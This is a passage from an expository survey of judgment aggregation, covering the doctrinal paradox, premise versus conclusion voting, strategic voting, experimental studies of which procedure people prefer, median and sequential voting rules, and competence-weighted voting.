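|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true, competence below 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A premise false, competence below 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
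| Competence above 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Conclusion voting does badly in the first row because it ignores partial knowledge. A judge who is right about the contract but wrong about the breach casts one correct vote and one incorrect vote under premise voting, but only a single, incorrect vote under conclusion voting. When a premise is false, losing this information does little harm, since a judge who is wrong about one premise often rejects R anyway. List notes that in this case conclusion voting approaches certainty faster than premise voting.

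These limits assume independent errors. In the earlier examples of a large electorate with a biased bloc, the range of bloc sizes for which only premise voting is correct is much wider than the range for which only conclusion voting is. If both premises are true and the bloc always votes no, only premise voting gives the correct verdict when the bloc makes up between 22% and 37.5% of voters. If one premise is false and the bloc always votes yes, only conclusion voting is correct when the bloc makes up between 37.5% and about 40.5%.

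### Weighing false acceptances against false rejections

A court may consider it worse to hold an innocent defendant liable than to turn away a deserving plaintiff. Alabert and Farré compare the procedures with this in mind, using a method that engineers developed to assess signal detectors. For each rule they calculate the probability of rejecting R when it is true and the probability of accepting it when it is false. For the second figure they take the worst case, in which exactly one premise is false. A rule's score is

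½ − [*w* × (false acceptance rate) + (1 − *w*) × (false rejection rate)],

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on false acceptances. A perfect rule scores one half.

They also introduce a compromise, the *path-by-path rule*. It accepts R if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. Suppose three of seven judges cast (1,1,1), two cast (1,0,0) and two cast (0,1,0). Conclusion voting rejects R by four to three. The path-by-path rule accepts it, because three judges accept both premises, while only two reject P and only two reject Q. If one of the three switches to (0,0,0), the rule rejects R, although both premises still pass, now by four to three. With three or five judges, the rule always agrees with conclusion voting.

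For eleven judges, the rules perform as follows:

| Competence | | Premise voting | Path-by-path | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | R accepted when true | 0.568 | 0.257 | 0.166 |
| | R accepted when false | 0.186 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| 0.75 | R accepted when true | 0.933 | 0.778 | 0.665 |
| | R accepted when false | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | R accepted when true | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
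| | R accepted when false | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

At competence 0.6, switching from conclusion voting to premise voting raises the rate of correct acceptances by 40 percentage points and the rate of false acceptances by 16. Alabert and Farré prove that when false acceptances and false rejections are weighted equally, premise voting has the best score for every odd group of three or more and every competence above one half. The same is true if false rejections count for more.

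If false acceptances count for more than false rejections, the best rule depends on the judges' competence. With eleven judges and competence 0.6, premise voting is best while *w* is below 0.69, the path-by-path rule is best from there to 0.82, and conclusion voting is best above that. Premise voting therefore remains best until a false acceptance counts 2.3 times as much as a false rejection. This threshold rises to nearly seven times at competence 0.75 and about 23 times at 0.9. With three judges the condition is simpler: premise voting is better exactly when *w* is smaller than the judges' competence.

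Alabert and Farré "dare claim" a complete solution to the doctrinal paradox, because a group that fixes *w* in advance always knows which rule to use. This claim is too strong even if their assumptions hold. The weight has to reflect how often each kind of case comes up as well as how harmful each error is. If few plaintiffs deserve to win, there are more opportunities for false acceptances, so *w* should be higher even if both errors do equal harm. A court rarely knows what share of plaintiffs deserve to win, or how competent its judges are.

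They also calculate that more competent voters can reach the same reliability with a much smaller committee. Premise voting requires 95 voters with competence 0.6, 13 with competence 0.75, or five with competence 0.9 to accept a true conclusion with probability 0.95. Rejecting a false conclusion with the same probability requires only 65, nine or three voters, respectively. The choice of rule matters most when competence is between about 0.6 and 0.8.

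### Voting against a premise to change the verdict

So far, all the judges have voted as they believe. In the contract case, judge 2 accepts that there was a contract but thinks the defendant is not liable. Under premise voting, the court finds the defendant liable. If judge 2 votes that there was no contract, P fails by two to one and the defendant wins. Judge 3 can get the same result by voting that there was no breach.

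Under conclusion voting, neither judge has a reason to misreport. The judges vote only on liability, and a false vote could only move the verdict away from the one the judge believes is correct.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a decision, which depends only on the rule, from the incentive to do so, which also depends on what voters want. *Outcome-oriented* voters care only about the conclusion, while *reason-oriented* voters care about the group's answers to the premises. A reason-oriented judge 2 would not vote against the contract, because the court would then get that question wrong in the judge's view. Premise voting is strategy-proof for such voters, meaning that none of them can gain by misreporting.

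For outcome-oriented voters, the two procedures produce the same verdicts in equilibrium. Those who reject R vote no on both premises, and those who accept R vote yes on both. The ballots in the contract case become (1,1,1), (0,0,0) and (0,0,0), so the court finds the defendant not liable under either procedure. Under premise voting, it also records that there was no contract and no breach, although two of its judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach.

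Premise voting loses its advantage in accuracy when judges are outcome-oriented. With eleven such judges of competence 0.6, the probability of accepting a true conclusion falls from 0.57 to 0.17. A group that adopts premise voting to make better use of its members' knowledge is therefore relying on them to care about the premises.

In their 2026 paper on the median rule, Dietrich and List say that a voter can manipulate an issue if the group's answer differs from the voter's sincere one and some false ballot would move the group's answer towards the voter's. The voter may lie about that issue or about another one.

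Averaging, for example, is easy to manipulate. The second of the three experts who estimated GDP believed it was 3,393 billion euros, while the average estimate was 3,016 billion. This expert could raise the average to 3,219 billion by reporting 4,000 billion. The median would stay at 2,900 billion if the expert reported any figure above that.

Their second theorem states that if a rule accepts all combinations of consistent ballots and nobody can manipulate it, it must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. To see why independence is necessary for yes/no issues, suppose the group's answer on R changes although nobody has changed their vote on R. If we change the ballots one at a time, at some point a single voter changes the result on R by changing only their answers on other issues. That voter's opinion on R is the same on both ballots, so it matches one of the two results.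 If the voter's sincere ballot leads to the other result, the voter gains by submitting the other ballot.

The third theorem follows from this and from their first theorem, which shows that six conditions are incompatible. For the linked issues that the first theorem covers, no rule is immune to manipulation if it also accepts all consistent ballots, gives consistent decisions, treats voters alike and satisfies pairwise neutrality. Premise voting can be manipulated on the conclusion but not on the premises. Issue-by-issue majority is immune but can be inconsistent, and the unanimity rule is immune and consistent but violates pairwise neutrality. Conclusion voting is immune only because it doesn't decide the premises.

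Dietrich and List point out that voters may not take every opportunity to manipulate, depending on how much they know about one another's judgments and whether they value honesty. In the contract case, however, a judge who cares only about defeating liability can vote no on both premises without knowing anything about the other judges, because an additional no can never help the plaintiff.

### Voters who all want the truth

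Voters may have reason to vote strategically, against their own evidence, even when they all want the correct answer, as David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks first observed in 1996. Suppose three jurors can convict only unanimously, each has evidence that is right 60% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. A juror whose evidence points to innocence can affect the verdict only if the other two vote guilty. If those two are voting honestly, their evidence points to guilt and together outweighs the juror's own, so the juror does better to vote guilty.

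Bozbay (2015), in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, asks whether any voting rule can avoid this problem when questions are linked. The rule must make honest voting efficient, meaning that the decision is as good as if the voters had pooled all their evidence. When voters share an aim, efficient voting is also an equilibrium, so no voter can improve the outcome by voting differently. For a single question or two independent ones, some rule always makes honest voting efficient, and it is usually a quota rule.

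In one of Bozbay's examples, the European Commission considers funding a candidate country. It has to judge whether the country has met its political benchmarks (P) and whether its economy is unstable (Q). A country that has not met the benchmarks always has an unstable economy, so (0,0) is impossible. This constraint cannot make issue-by-issue majority voting inconsistent, because it is a clause with only two literals, "P or Q".

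A voter's evidence may itself be inconsistent. For example, one source may suggest that the country has missed its benchmarks, and another that its economy is stable. This voter cannot cast (0,0), and in Bozbay's model must follow one source and ignore the other, casting (1,0) or (0,1).

If the voters want the correct answer to both questions, no rule then makes honest voting efficient. Suppose everyone's evidence points to (0,0). They might all vote (1,0) or all vote (0,1), and the rule would have to reach the same decision either way, because the evidence is the same. It would then also reach that decision when everyone has evidence for (1,0) and when everyone has evidence for (0,1), but it cannot be the best decision in both cases.

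The result is slightly better if voters care only about the action that follows. Suppose the Commission should pay only if both answers are yes. A suitable rule then exists if and only if paying is the best decision when, and only when, all the evidence supports it. The rule must require unanimity for payment, so voting on payment alone, with unanimity required for a yes, would work equally well.

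This condition is very restrictive. Suppose evidence on each question is right 60% of the time and the two states in which payment would be wrong are equally likely. By Bozbay's formulas, the prior probability that payment is right then has to lie between about 0.23 and 0.33 for three voters, and between 0.011 and 0.018 for eleven. (Bozbay's own numerical example gives 0.2 as a suitable value for three voters and 0.3 as an unsuitable one, which does not fit these formulas.)

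Allowing abstention removes the obstacle, because voters with contradictory evidence no longer have to cast the same ballots as voters with good evidence for (1,0) or (0,1). The votes then reveal everyone's evidence, and there is always a rule that selects the best decision given that evidence. A suitable rule also exists if contradictory evidence never occurs. The negative result therefore has less to do with the links between questions than with forcing some voters to misstate what they know. A group could avoid much of the problem by letting its members answer "I don't know".

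Bozbay also describes work by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz, who compare premise and conclusion voting among strategic voters with a shared aim. Premise voting uses information more efficiently, but the difference vanishes as the group grows. In List's limiting results, by contrast, a large, moderately competent group that votes on the conclusion always rejects a true one. List assumes that voters report their own conclusions, while strategic voters also consider when their votes will change the outcome.

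### Which procedure people choose

Few researchers have asked what people without a theory of voting would do. The review article *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* found "very little data" on the question.

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a story about seven administrators who must decide whether to move an employee to a new position that requires someone both young and trilingual. Four administrators consider the employee young and four consider her trilingual, but only two think she is both. Participants saw all the votes and a description of both procedures, and said on a five-point scale which procedure they agreed with more.

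Some participants read that the position was much coveted, and others that nobody wanted it. For half of them, the second requirement was long experience in managing teams, which young people are less likely to have. These are the shares that preferred separate votes on the two criteria:

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Position nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

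Separate votes would give the employee the job. Participants were more willing to use them when the job was a promotion, which Bonnefon attributes to leniency. They were also somewhat more willing when the criteria are rarely met together, perhaps because the company would otherwise struggle to find anyone. Simplicity had a much larger effect than either of these factors. Most participants found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who did were more likely to prefer it.

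A follow-up study, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), tested whether the same person would switch procedures. In the first experiment, 260 people saw the same pattern of votes twice. The first time, seven experts had judged whether an employee was competent and whether he was motivated. The second time, after two unrelated tasks, the experts had judged whether an employee was incompetent and whether he was unmotivated. In the positive version, 61% of participants followed the majorities on the separate questions and concluded that the employee was "competent and motivated". In the negative version, 45% did the same and concluded that he was "incompetent and unmotivated".

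A second experiment, with 244 other people, used "or" instead of "and", so a single vote on the combined description now led to acceptance. 57% accepted "competent or motivated", but only 44% accepted "incompetent or unmotivated". So in all four versions, most people chose the procedure kinder to the employee.

Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the difference, although Bonnefon considers this unlikely. A more important limitation is that participants in both studies knew how the votes had gone, so they could choose a procedure for its result, as an outcome-oriented judge would. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which procedure people would choose before a vote, but they give a group good reason to choose one then.

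### Whether a group owes reasons or only a verdict

If a group has a duty to explain itself, accuracy and strategy are not enough to decide between the two procedures. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List contrasts two positions. On the *minimal liberal account*, a group should decide only what to do, and its members can keep their reasons private, which suggests voting on the conclusion. On the *comprehensive deliberative account*, the group should also decide collectively on the reasons, which suggests voting on the premises.

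The minimal account draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized" agreements. Citizens may agree that people have inalienable rights but disagree about where those rights come from. A state that adopted one philosophical view of their source would alienate people who support the same rights for other reasons, and it is unclear what the state would gain. On this account, agreement on deeper reasons is often unnecessary and unattainable, and seeking it is often divisive.

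On the deliberative account, majority support does not by itself make a decision legitimate, because the majority may be acting on a passing passion. Pettit holds that a group, like a person, should be able to justify its actions when challenged. Under the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal of integrity, the group's judgments should also be coherent across issues and over time. A court that uses conclusion voting can tell the losing plaintiff that most judges found no liability, but not whether the claim failed because of the contract or the breach.

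Some evidence suggests that discussing the reasons improves a group's work. Bonnefon cites a 1983 study by Reid Hastie and colleagues in which juries that first discussed the facts deliberated more thoroughly and were more satisfied than juries that began with the verdict. In a 1991 experiment by Tatsuya Kameda, outvoted participants accepted the group's judgment more readily if the group had discussed the separate elements. But these findings concern how people deliberate, and a jury can discuss every premise and still vote only on the verdict.

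The strongest objection to premise voting is that it can produce a decision that every voter opposes. List describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons, such as its beauty, its biodiversity, its religious significance or its value to tourism, and each reason has only minority support. If the legislature voted on the reasons and protected the habitat only if at least one passed, it would leave the habitat unprotected. Premise voting would likewise make the three employees in the earlier example buy a safety device that none of them wants to pay for.

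These examples count against premise voting where the members mainly need to agree on an action. They are less persuasive for a court, whose findings about a contract may matter in later disputes between the same parties. But a court's duty to give reasons supports premise voting only if the judges vote sincerely on the premises. If they vote strategically, the court may publish reasons that most of its members do not believe.

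### What counts as a premise

Premise voting also requires the group to decide which questions are the premises, and this choice can determine the verdict. Suppose all three judges agree that the contract was valid, and that there was a breach if and only if the defendant did a certain act and the contract prohibited it. Judge 1 accepts both points, judge 2 accepts only that the defendant did the act, and judge 3 accepts only that the contract prohibited it. If the court votes on breach as a single premise, that premise fails two to one and the defendant wins. If the court votes on the act and the prohibition separately, both pass two to one and the plaintiff wins.

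Splitting a premise in this way can only help the plaintiff, because a majority that accepts the whole premise also accepts each part. The parties therefore have opposite interests in how finely the court divides the questions. Conclusion voting avoids this problem, since each judge's verdict is the same however the court lists the premises.

The wording of the premises also matters. Alabert and Farré note that if P is "a contract existed" and Q is "the defendant breached it", a judge who votes no on P must also vote no on Q. The ballot (0,1,0) is then impossible, and the contract case cannot arise. Miyashita's version avoids this problem by using different premises: that the defendant did a certain act, and that he had a contractual obligation not to do it. A judge can accept either without the other.

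Sometimes it isn't clear which questions are the premises and which is the conclusion. List gives the example of three experts who consider whether emissions are above a critical threshold, whether emissions above that threshold would cause significant warming, and whether there will be significant warming. The first expert accepts all three propositions, the second accepts only that emissions are above the threshold, and the third accepts only that emissions above the threshold would cause significant warming. Majorities therefore accept the first two propositions but reject the third.

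If the first two propositions are the premises, the panel has to predict warming. But a panel that is confident that emissions above the threshold would cause significant warming, and that there will be no such warming, should conclude that emissions are below the threshold. And if its premises are that emissions are above the threshold and that there will be no significant warming, it has to reject the conditional. Each of these decisions is consistent, keeps two of the majority's answers and reverses the third.

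## Rules that choose a consistent set of answers as a whole

Premise voting works only if the group can agree on which questions are the premises. A group can avoid that problem by voting on complete, consistent sets of answers. Under the contract rule, a court then has four options, (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), and uses the votes on all three questions to choose among them.

### The fewest disagreements

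The *median rule* chooses the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the ballots. Each voter adds one disagreement for every issue on which his or her answer differs from the decision. This is the Kemeny rule that came up in connection with bribery, and Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, found it in the literature under five names. (Dietrich and List use the same name for taking the median on each issue separately.)

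Suppose three of seven judges cast (1,1,1), two cast (1,0,0) and two cast (0,1,0). Both premises pass by five to two and the conclusion fails by four to three, so the majority answers are inconsistent. The four possible decisions have these disagreements:

| Decision | With the three (1,1,1) ballots | With the two (1,0,0) ballots | With the two (0,1,0) ballots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
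| (1,0,0) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| (0,1,0) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| (0,0,0) | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

The median decision is (1,1,1), so the defendant is liable.

A quicker way to get these totals is to start from the majority answers, (1,1,0), which have seven disagreements, the fewest of any set of answers, consistent or not. Reversing one of them adds as many disagreements as that answer's lead, which is three votes for each premise and one vote for "not liable". The median rule therefore restores consistency by reversing the answers with the smallest combined lead. If the majority answers are consistent, the rule does not change them.

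The same method works when no question looks like a premise or a conclusion. In *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, de Haan and colleagues (2020) describe eleven technicians who examine a broken system with four components. They know that component 1 is faulty, or component 3 is, or components 2 and 4 both are. Three technicians blame only component 1, three blame only component 3, four blame components 2 and 4, and one blames components 3 and 4. A majority therefore finds each component in working order, which contradicts what they know. The leads are five, three, three and one for components 1 to 4 respectively. Declaring component 1 faulty would reverse a lead of five, and declaring components 2 and 4 faulty would reverse leads totalling four. Declaring only component 3 faulty reverses a lead of three, so that is the median diagnosis, even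 though more technicians blamed components 2 and 4.

The median rule adds up voters' disagreements with a ballot. Adding up their squares instead could overturn a consistent majority decision. Suppose 51 of 100 voters cast (1,0,0) and 49 cast (0,1,0). With squares, (1,0,0) scores 49 × 4 = 196 and (0,0,0) scores 100, so the group would adopt a ballot that nobody cast over one that a majority cast. With plain disagreements, the scores are 98 and 100, so the majority's ballot wins. Nehring and colleagues consider all rules that raise each voter's number of disagreements to some power before adding them. They prove that if at least one permitted ballot lies between two others, the median rule is the only one of these that always keeps a consistent majority decision.

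### How well it does on the contract rule

In the original case with three judges, the median rule doesn't select a single set of answers. Each majority answer leads by one vote, so (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) tie with four disagreements each.

In larger courts, the median rule accepts the conclusion if the judges who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. This is the same as Alabert and Farré's path-by-path rule if the court breaks ties in the defendant's favour. With eleven judges, the median rule therefore accepts a true conclusion more often than conclusion voting but less often than premise voting.

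The condition also gives a threshold for very large groups. If both premises are true and voters have competence *p* on each, a share *p*² accept both and a share 1 − *p* reject any given premise. The median decision is (1,1,1) if *p*² is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above about 0.618. Between 0.618 and 0.71, majority voting is inconsistent and the median rule corrects the mistake. Between 0.5 and 0.618, the conclusion fails by a larger margin than either premise passes, so the median rule reverses a premise. The group then decides (1,0,0) or (0,1,0) and is wrong on two questions, while the inconsistent majority decision is wrong on only one.

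### What one changed ballot can do

Suppose a faulty voter who casts (0,0,0) replaces one of the three judges who cast (1,1,1). The majority answers are still (1,1,0), but the totals are now 11 for (1,1,1), 9 for (1,0,0), 9 for (0,1,0) and 10 for (0,0,0). The defendant is no longer liable, and the court has to break a tie between finding no contract and finding no breach.

A single ballot has this much influence because it counts on every issue. If two decisions differ on *k* issues, changing one ballot can move the gap between their totals by up to 2*k*. Here (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) differ on two issues, and the gap moved by four, from two in favour of liability to two against. The margin test for whole decisions is therefore that a median decision is certain to remain the outcome after *b* ballots change if it beats every rival by more than 2*b* times the number of issues on which the two differ.

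Otherwise honest judges who care about the outcome can also exploit the rule. If one of the two judges who found a contract but no breach votes (0,0,0) instead, (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) tie with nine disagreements each, and the defendant has a chance of winning.

### Other ways to repair the majority's answers

The *Slater rule* makes the set of answers consistent by reversing as few majority answers as possible, regardless of the size of each majority. For the seven judges, it gives a three-way tie because reversing any one of the three answers is enough.

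The *ranked-agenda rule* goes through the answers from the most popular to the least and accepts each one that is compatible with those already accepted. For the seven judges, P and Q come first with five votes each, so the court has to find the defendant liable. The median rule gives the same result here, but the two rules can differ. In an example by Lang and colleagues, 17 voters judge "P and A", "P and B", Q, and "P and Q". The first two pass by 10 to 7, Q passes by 13 to 4, and "P and Q" fails by 11 to 6. The median rule reverses only the answer on "P and Q", which has a lead of five votes. The ranked-agenda rule accepts Q and "not both P and Q" first, and then has to reverse the answers on "P and A" and "P and B", which have leads of three votes each. It gives priority to larger majorities, but sometimes overrules more votes in total than the median rule.

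Camps and colleagues adjust the votes before counting them. They hold that a statement deserves at least as much support as the least supported of the statements that together imply it. Only three of the seven judges accept R, but P and Q imply R and have five votes each, so R's support rises to five. Q and "not R" imply "not P", so support for "not P" rises from two to four, and support for "not Q" rises to four in the same way. The better-supported answer to each question then wins, which is yes by five to four on all three.

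With the faulty ballot, the adjusted support is five to four against R and four to four on each premise. The court then finds no liability and leaves the contract and the breach undecided. This seems better than choosing arbitrarily between two findings that the votes support equally. Camps and colleagues also prove that their method keeps any consistent majority decision and any answer that all the voters agree on, if the voters' own ballots are consistent.

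### Deciding one question at a time

All these rules need every vote before they can give an answer, but real groups often settle questions one after another, and earlier decisions bind later ones. In *sequential voting*, the group decides each issue by majority unless its earlier decisions imply an answer.

The order of the votes can change the decision. If the seven judges vote on P, then Q, then R, both premises pass, so R follows and the decision is (1,1,1), despite the four votes against liability. This order is equivalent to premise voting. If they vote on P, then R, then Q, they accept the contract and reject liability. Together, these imply by law that there was no breach, so the decision is (1,0,0), despite the five votes for a breach. Starting with Q and then R gives (0,1,0). In each case, the majority loses on the last question.

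No order gives (0,0,0), because it is not in what Nehring and colleagues call the *Condorcet set*. A consistent decision belongs to this set if no other consistent decision agrees with the majority on all the same issues and at least one more. Here the majority answers are (1,1,0), so (1,1,1) agrees with them on P and Q, (1,0,0) on P and R, and (0,1,0) on Q and R. But (0,0,0) agrees only on R, so both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) improve on it.

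Nehring and colleagues prove that the Condorcet set contains exactly the decisions that sequential voting can produce. In sequential voting, the group reverses a majority answer only when earlier decisions force it to, so no consistent decision can keep all the majority answers it kept and add another. Conversely, the group can reach any decision in the set by voting first on the issues where that decision agrees with the majority, since those answers then determine the rest.

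If the majority answers are consistent, they are the only member of the set. Otherwise the set has at least three members, because the majority answers then contain a minimal inconsistent set of three or more answers, and the group can give up any one of these while keeping the others. If nine premises all pass and the conclusion fails, there are ten possible decisions. One accepts every premise and the conclusion, and each of the other nine rejects the conclusion and a single premise.

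The median rule and the Slater rule always choose decisions in the Condorcet set. Nehring and colleagues also show that any decision in that set can win under a version of the median rule that weights the issues unequally. For the seven judges, (1,1,1) wins if all issues count equally, but a decision for the defendant wins if liability counts more than three times as much as each premise. A group that adopts the median rule therefore also chooses how much each issue counts, even if it never discusses the weights.

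The Condorcet set depends only on which side wins each issue. The majority answers were (1,1,0) both before and after the faulty voter changed the median verdict, so the set stayed the same. A faulty voter can change the set less easily than the median verdict, but the set can leave more verdicts to choose from.

### The power of whoever sets the order

Someone who knows how the others will vote and controls the order of voting can choose any decision in the Condorcet set. If nobody controls the order, the size of the set measures how much the decision depends on historical accident. According to Nehring and colleagues, an issue can go either way exactly when the majority's answer to it belongs to a minimal inconsistent set of majority answers. If a court hears two unrelated suits and contradicts itself only in the first, the order of voting can't affect the decision in the second.

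For rankings, this power can be very large. In one of their examples, a third of the voters rank four alternatives A > B > C > D, a third B > C > D > A, and a third C > D > A > B. The Condorcet set contains five of the 24 possible rankings. Among those five, each alternative comes first at least once, and every pair of alternatives appears in both orders. Yet the majority's preferences are very nearly consistent, since reversing only the preference for A over B would give the ranking B > C > D > A.

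Suppose the person who sets the order favours D. The group votes first on D against A, then on A against B, then on B against C. D beats A, A beats B and B beats C, each by two to one, which commits the group to D > A > B > C. This places D above C, although every voter prefers C to D. Nehring and colleagues note that sequential voting can override unanimous opinion in this way. The median rule does not do so here, because it reverses only the majority preference for A over B and gives B > C > D > A.

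Sorting items into groups is just as unstable. Suppose majorities divide the items into two groups, except that a majority also puts one item from the first group together with one from the second. If at least one group has more than one item, the order of the votes can determine, for every pair of items, whether they end up together.

Committee elections are more constrained. If nine candidates win majorities for five seats, the person who sets the order can choose any of the 126 possible committees drawn from those nine, but cannot seat a candidate who lacks majority support.

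Budgets are the mildest case that Nehring and colleagues examine. Suppose three people divide 100 million euros among three public services and propose (40, 35, 25), (40, 30, 30) and (35, 35, 30). If they vote on whether each service should get at least one million, at least two million, and so on, the majority answers are the medians, 40, 35 and 30, which add up to 105. Sequential voting cuts the extra five million, and the order of the questions determines which services lose it. The result can be any of 21 budgets in whole millions, but no service loses more than five million, so at most 15 of the 300 questions can go either way. The number of such questions can't exceed the number of services times the overspend in millions, so whoever sets the order has little power when the inconsistency is small.

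Nehring and colleagues argue that every decision in the Condorcet set has a fair claim to represent the majority. That seems right as a minimum standard, since a decision outside the set overrules the majority on some issue when consistency doesn't require it. But the example with D shows that this standard is low. A group that votes in sequence should fix the order before anyone knows how members will vote.

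### Weighting voters by reliability

So far every ballot has counted equally. If some voters are more reliable than others, a group that wants correct answers should give the more reliable voters more weight.

Consider a single yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Voter *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, and the voters err independently. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of the observed votes is the product of *p*ᵢ for everyone who said yes and 1 − *p*ᵢ for everyone who said no. If the correct answer is no, the two factors change places. Dividing the first product by the second, we find that each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) and each no vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

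*w*ᵢ = log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)),

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. If one answer was more likely beforehand, the group adds the logarithm of its prior odds to that side.

A voter with competence 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with competence 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so the better voter outweighs five of the weaker voters but not six. A voter who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their no is evidence for yes.

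Weighting votes by the log-odds of each voter's competence can make a group much more accurate. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, give the example of three voters with competences 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, whose majority is right with probability 0.666. With log-odds weights, the third voter always outweighs the other two, so the group is right with probability 0.9.

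### Estimating reliability without the answers

Setting these weights requires knowing each voter's competence, and a group rarely has an answer key for checking past votes. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld suggested in 1983 that a group could use the majority's answers instead and measure how often each voter agreed with them. But weighting the votes may change some of those answers, and the weights would then be out of date.

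Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, solve this by repeating the process. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a guess at each voter's competence, such as Grofman and Feld's.
2. Use these competences to calculate the probability that the correct answer to each question is yes.
3. Set each voter's competence to the average probability that his or her answers were right.
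4. Return to the second step, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

This is an instance of the EM algorithm, a standard statistical method for estimation with missing data. The missing data here are the correct answers.

In one of their examples, five voters with competences 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92 answer ten questions. The majority gets only six right. The fifth voter is right on all ten but agrees with the majority on six, and so starts with an estimated competence of 0.6, the second lowest in the group. After repeated adjustment, the estimates are 0.45, 0.65, 0.83, 0.18 and 0.91, and the weighted vote is right on all ten questions. The fourth voter, who is usually wrong, helps because their vote has a negative weight.

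Baharad and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated trials for each of many settings. They drew voters' competences evenly from 0 to 1, requiring only that a unanimous vote be more likely right than wrong. The majority was right about 69% of the time, regardless of the number of voters. With a record of ten questions and a large group, the new procedure was right about 15 percentage points more often. With 100 questions, it was right 94% of the time, about four points more than Grofman and Feld's method.

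Most of the remaining errors occurred because we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the voters who look reliable are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Replacing every competence *p* with 1 − *p* and reversing every correct answer leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. We can distinguish the two cases only by the assumption about unanimous votes. When that assumption is weak, the procedure sometimes chooses the wrong case and gets every question wrong.

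### When a bloc agrees with itself

Shared errors are a more practical danger, because the procedure treats agreement between voters as evidence of competence. That is reasonable only if the voters err independently.

Suppose four of nine voters are so biased that they always vote no, and half the correct answers are yes. The other five voters are independent and have competence 0.7. The majority votes no whenever at least one of these five does, which happens on about 91% of the questions, so each member of the biased bloc starts with an estimated competence of 0.91. The independent voters agree with the majority only about 59% of the time. With weights based on these estimates, the bloc outvotes the other five. In the next round, the bloc members' estimates are close to 1 and the independent voters' are close to 0.5, and the procedure returns no as the correct answer to every question.

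It is then right on half the questions. A simple majority of the nine would be right on 58%, and a majority of the five independent voters on 84%. A longer record does not help, because the votes are more probable under the wrong estimates. The formula gives a much lower probability to four voters always agreeing by chance than to four voters agreeing because they are always right.

In this example, a group could see from the record that four people never vote yes. A bloc whose members read the same newspaper or trust the same misleading expert would be harder to spot if it voted yes on some questions and no on others. A few questions with known answers would help in either case, because the group could use them to check voters without relying on other voters' answers.

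### Why weighting does not restore consistency

Baharad and colleagues assume that the questions are independent, so they do not address inconsistency. Weighted voting on each issue is still an issue-by-issue rule, so the impossibility theorems apply to it when the questions are linked.

If judge 1 in the contract case has competence 0.8 and the other two have 0.7, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Each premise then passes by 2.23 to 0.85, but liability fails by 1.69 to 1.39, so the contradiction remains. The contradiction would disappear only if one judge outweighed the other two together and so became a dictator.

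Weights can also create contradictions under constraints that are safe for ordinary majority voting. Suppose P implies Q, and a voter with a negative weight casts the consistent ballot (0,1). The group in effect counts this as a ballot for (1,0), the only combination that the constraint forbids.

The same can happen if a voter's weight varies from issue to issue. Bradley and Thompson propose a rule that gives each person as many votes as there are issues and lets people concentrate them on the issues they know best. They argue that this is nearly as accurate as rule by the most competent and much fairer. But suppose one of two voters accepts both P and Q and puts both votes on P, while the other rejects both and puts both votes on Q. The group accepts P and rejects Q, although both voters hold consistent views. (Bradley and Thompson assume independent propositions.)

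A group can use weights and still get a consistent decision if it applies the weights to whole decisions. A weighted median rule counts each disagreement with a voter in proportion to that voter's weight. For the three judges above, reversing either premise adds 1.39 to the total disagreement, while reversing the verdict on liability adds only 0.31, so the decision is (1,1,1). The weights break the three-way tie that the unweighted rule left.

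This result has limited application. A judge with competence 0.7 on each premise accepts a true conclusion less than half the time, so one weight per judge cannot be right for all three questions. If judges infer R from their views of P and Q, their votes on R add no information. When their errors on the two premises are independent and neither premise bears on the other, taking a weighted vote on each premise and inferring the conclusion from the results gives the most probable complete set of answers. The weighted median rule makes more sense when no question is clearly a premise.

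### The cost of finding the median decision

Endriss and colleagues show that the time needed to count votes issue by issue, or to use premise voting, grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The median rule is harder to compute because the group has to search through the consistent decisions, and 50 issues allow up to about 10¹⁵ of them.

For a single conjunction, the median rule can repair any contradiction by reversing the majority answer with the smallest lead. Repairs become difficult when many constraints interlock, so that fixing one contradiction creates another.

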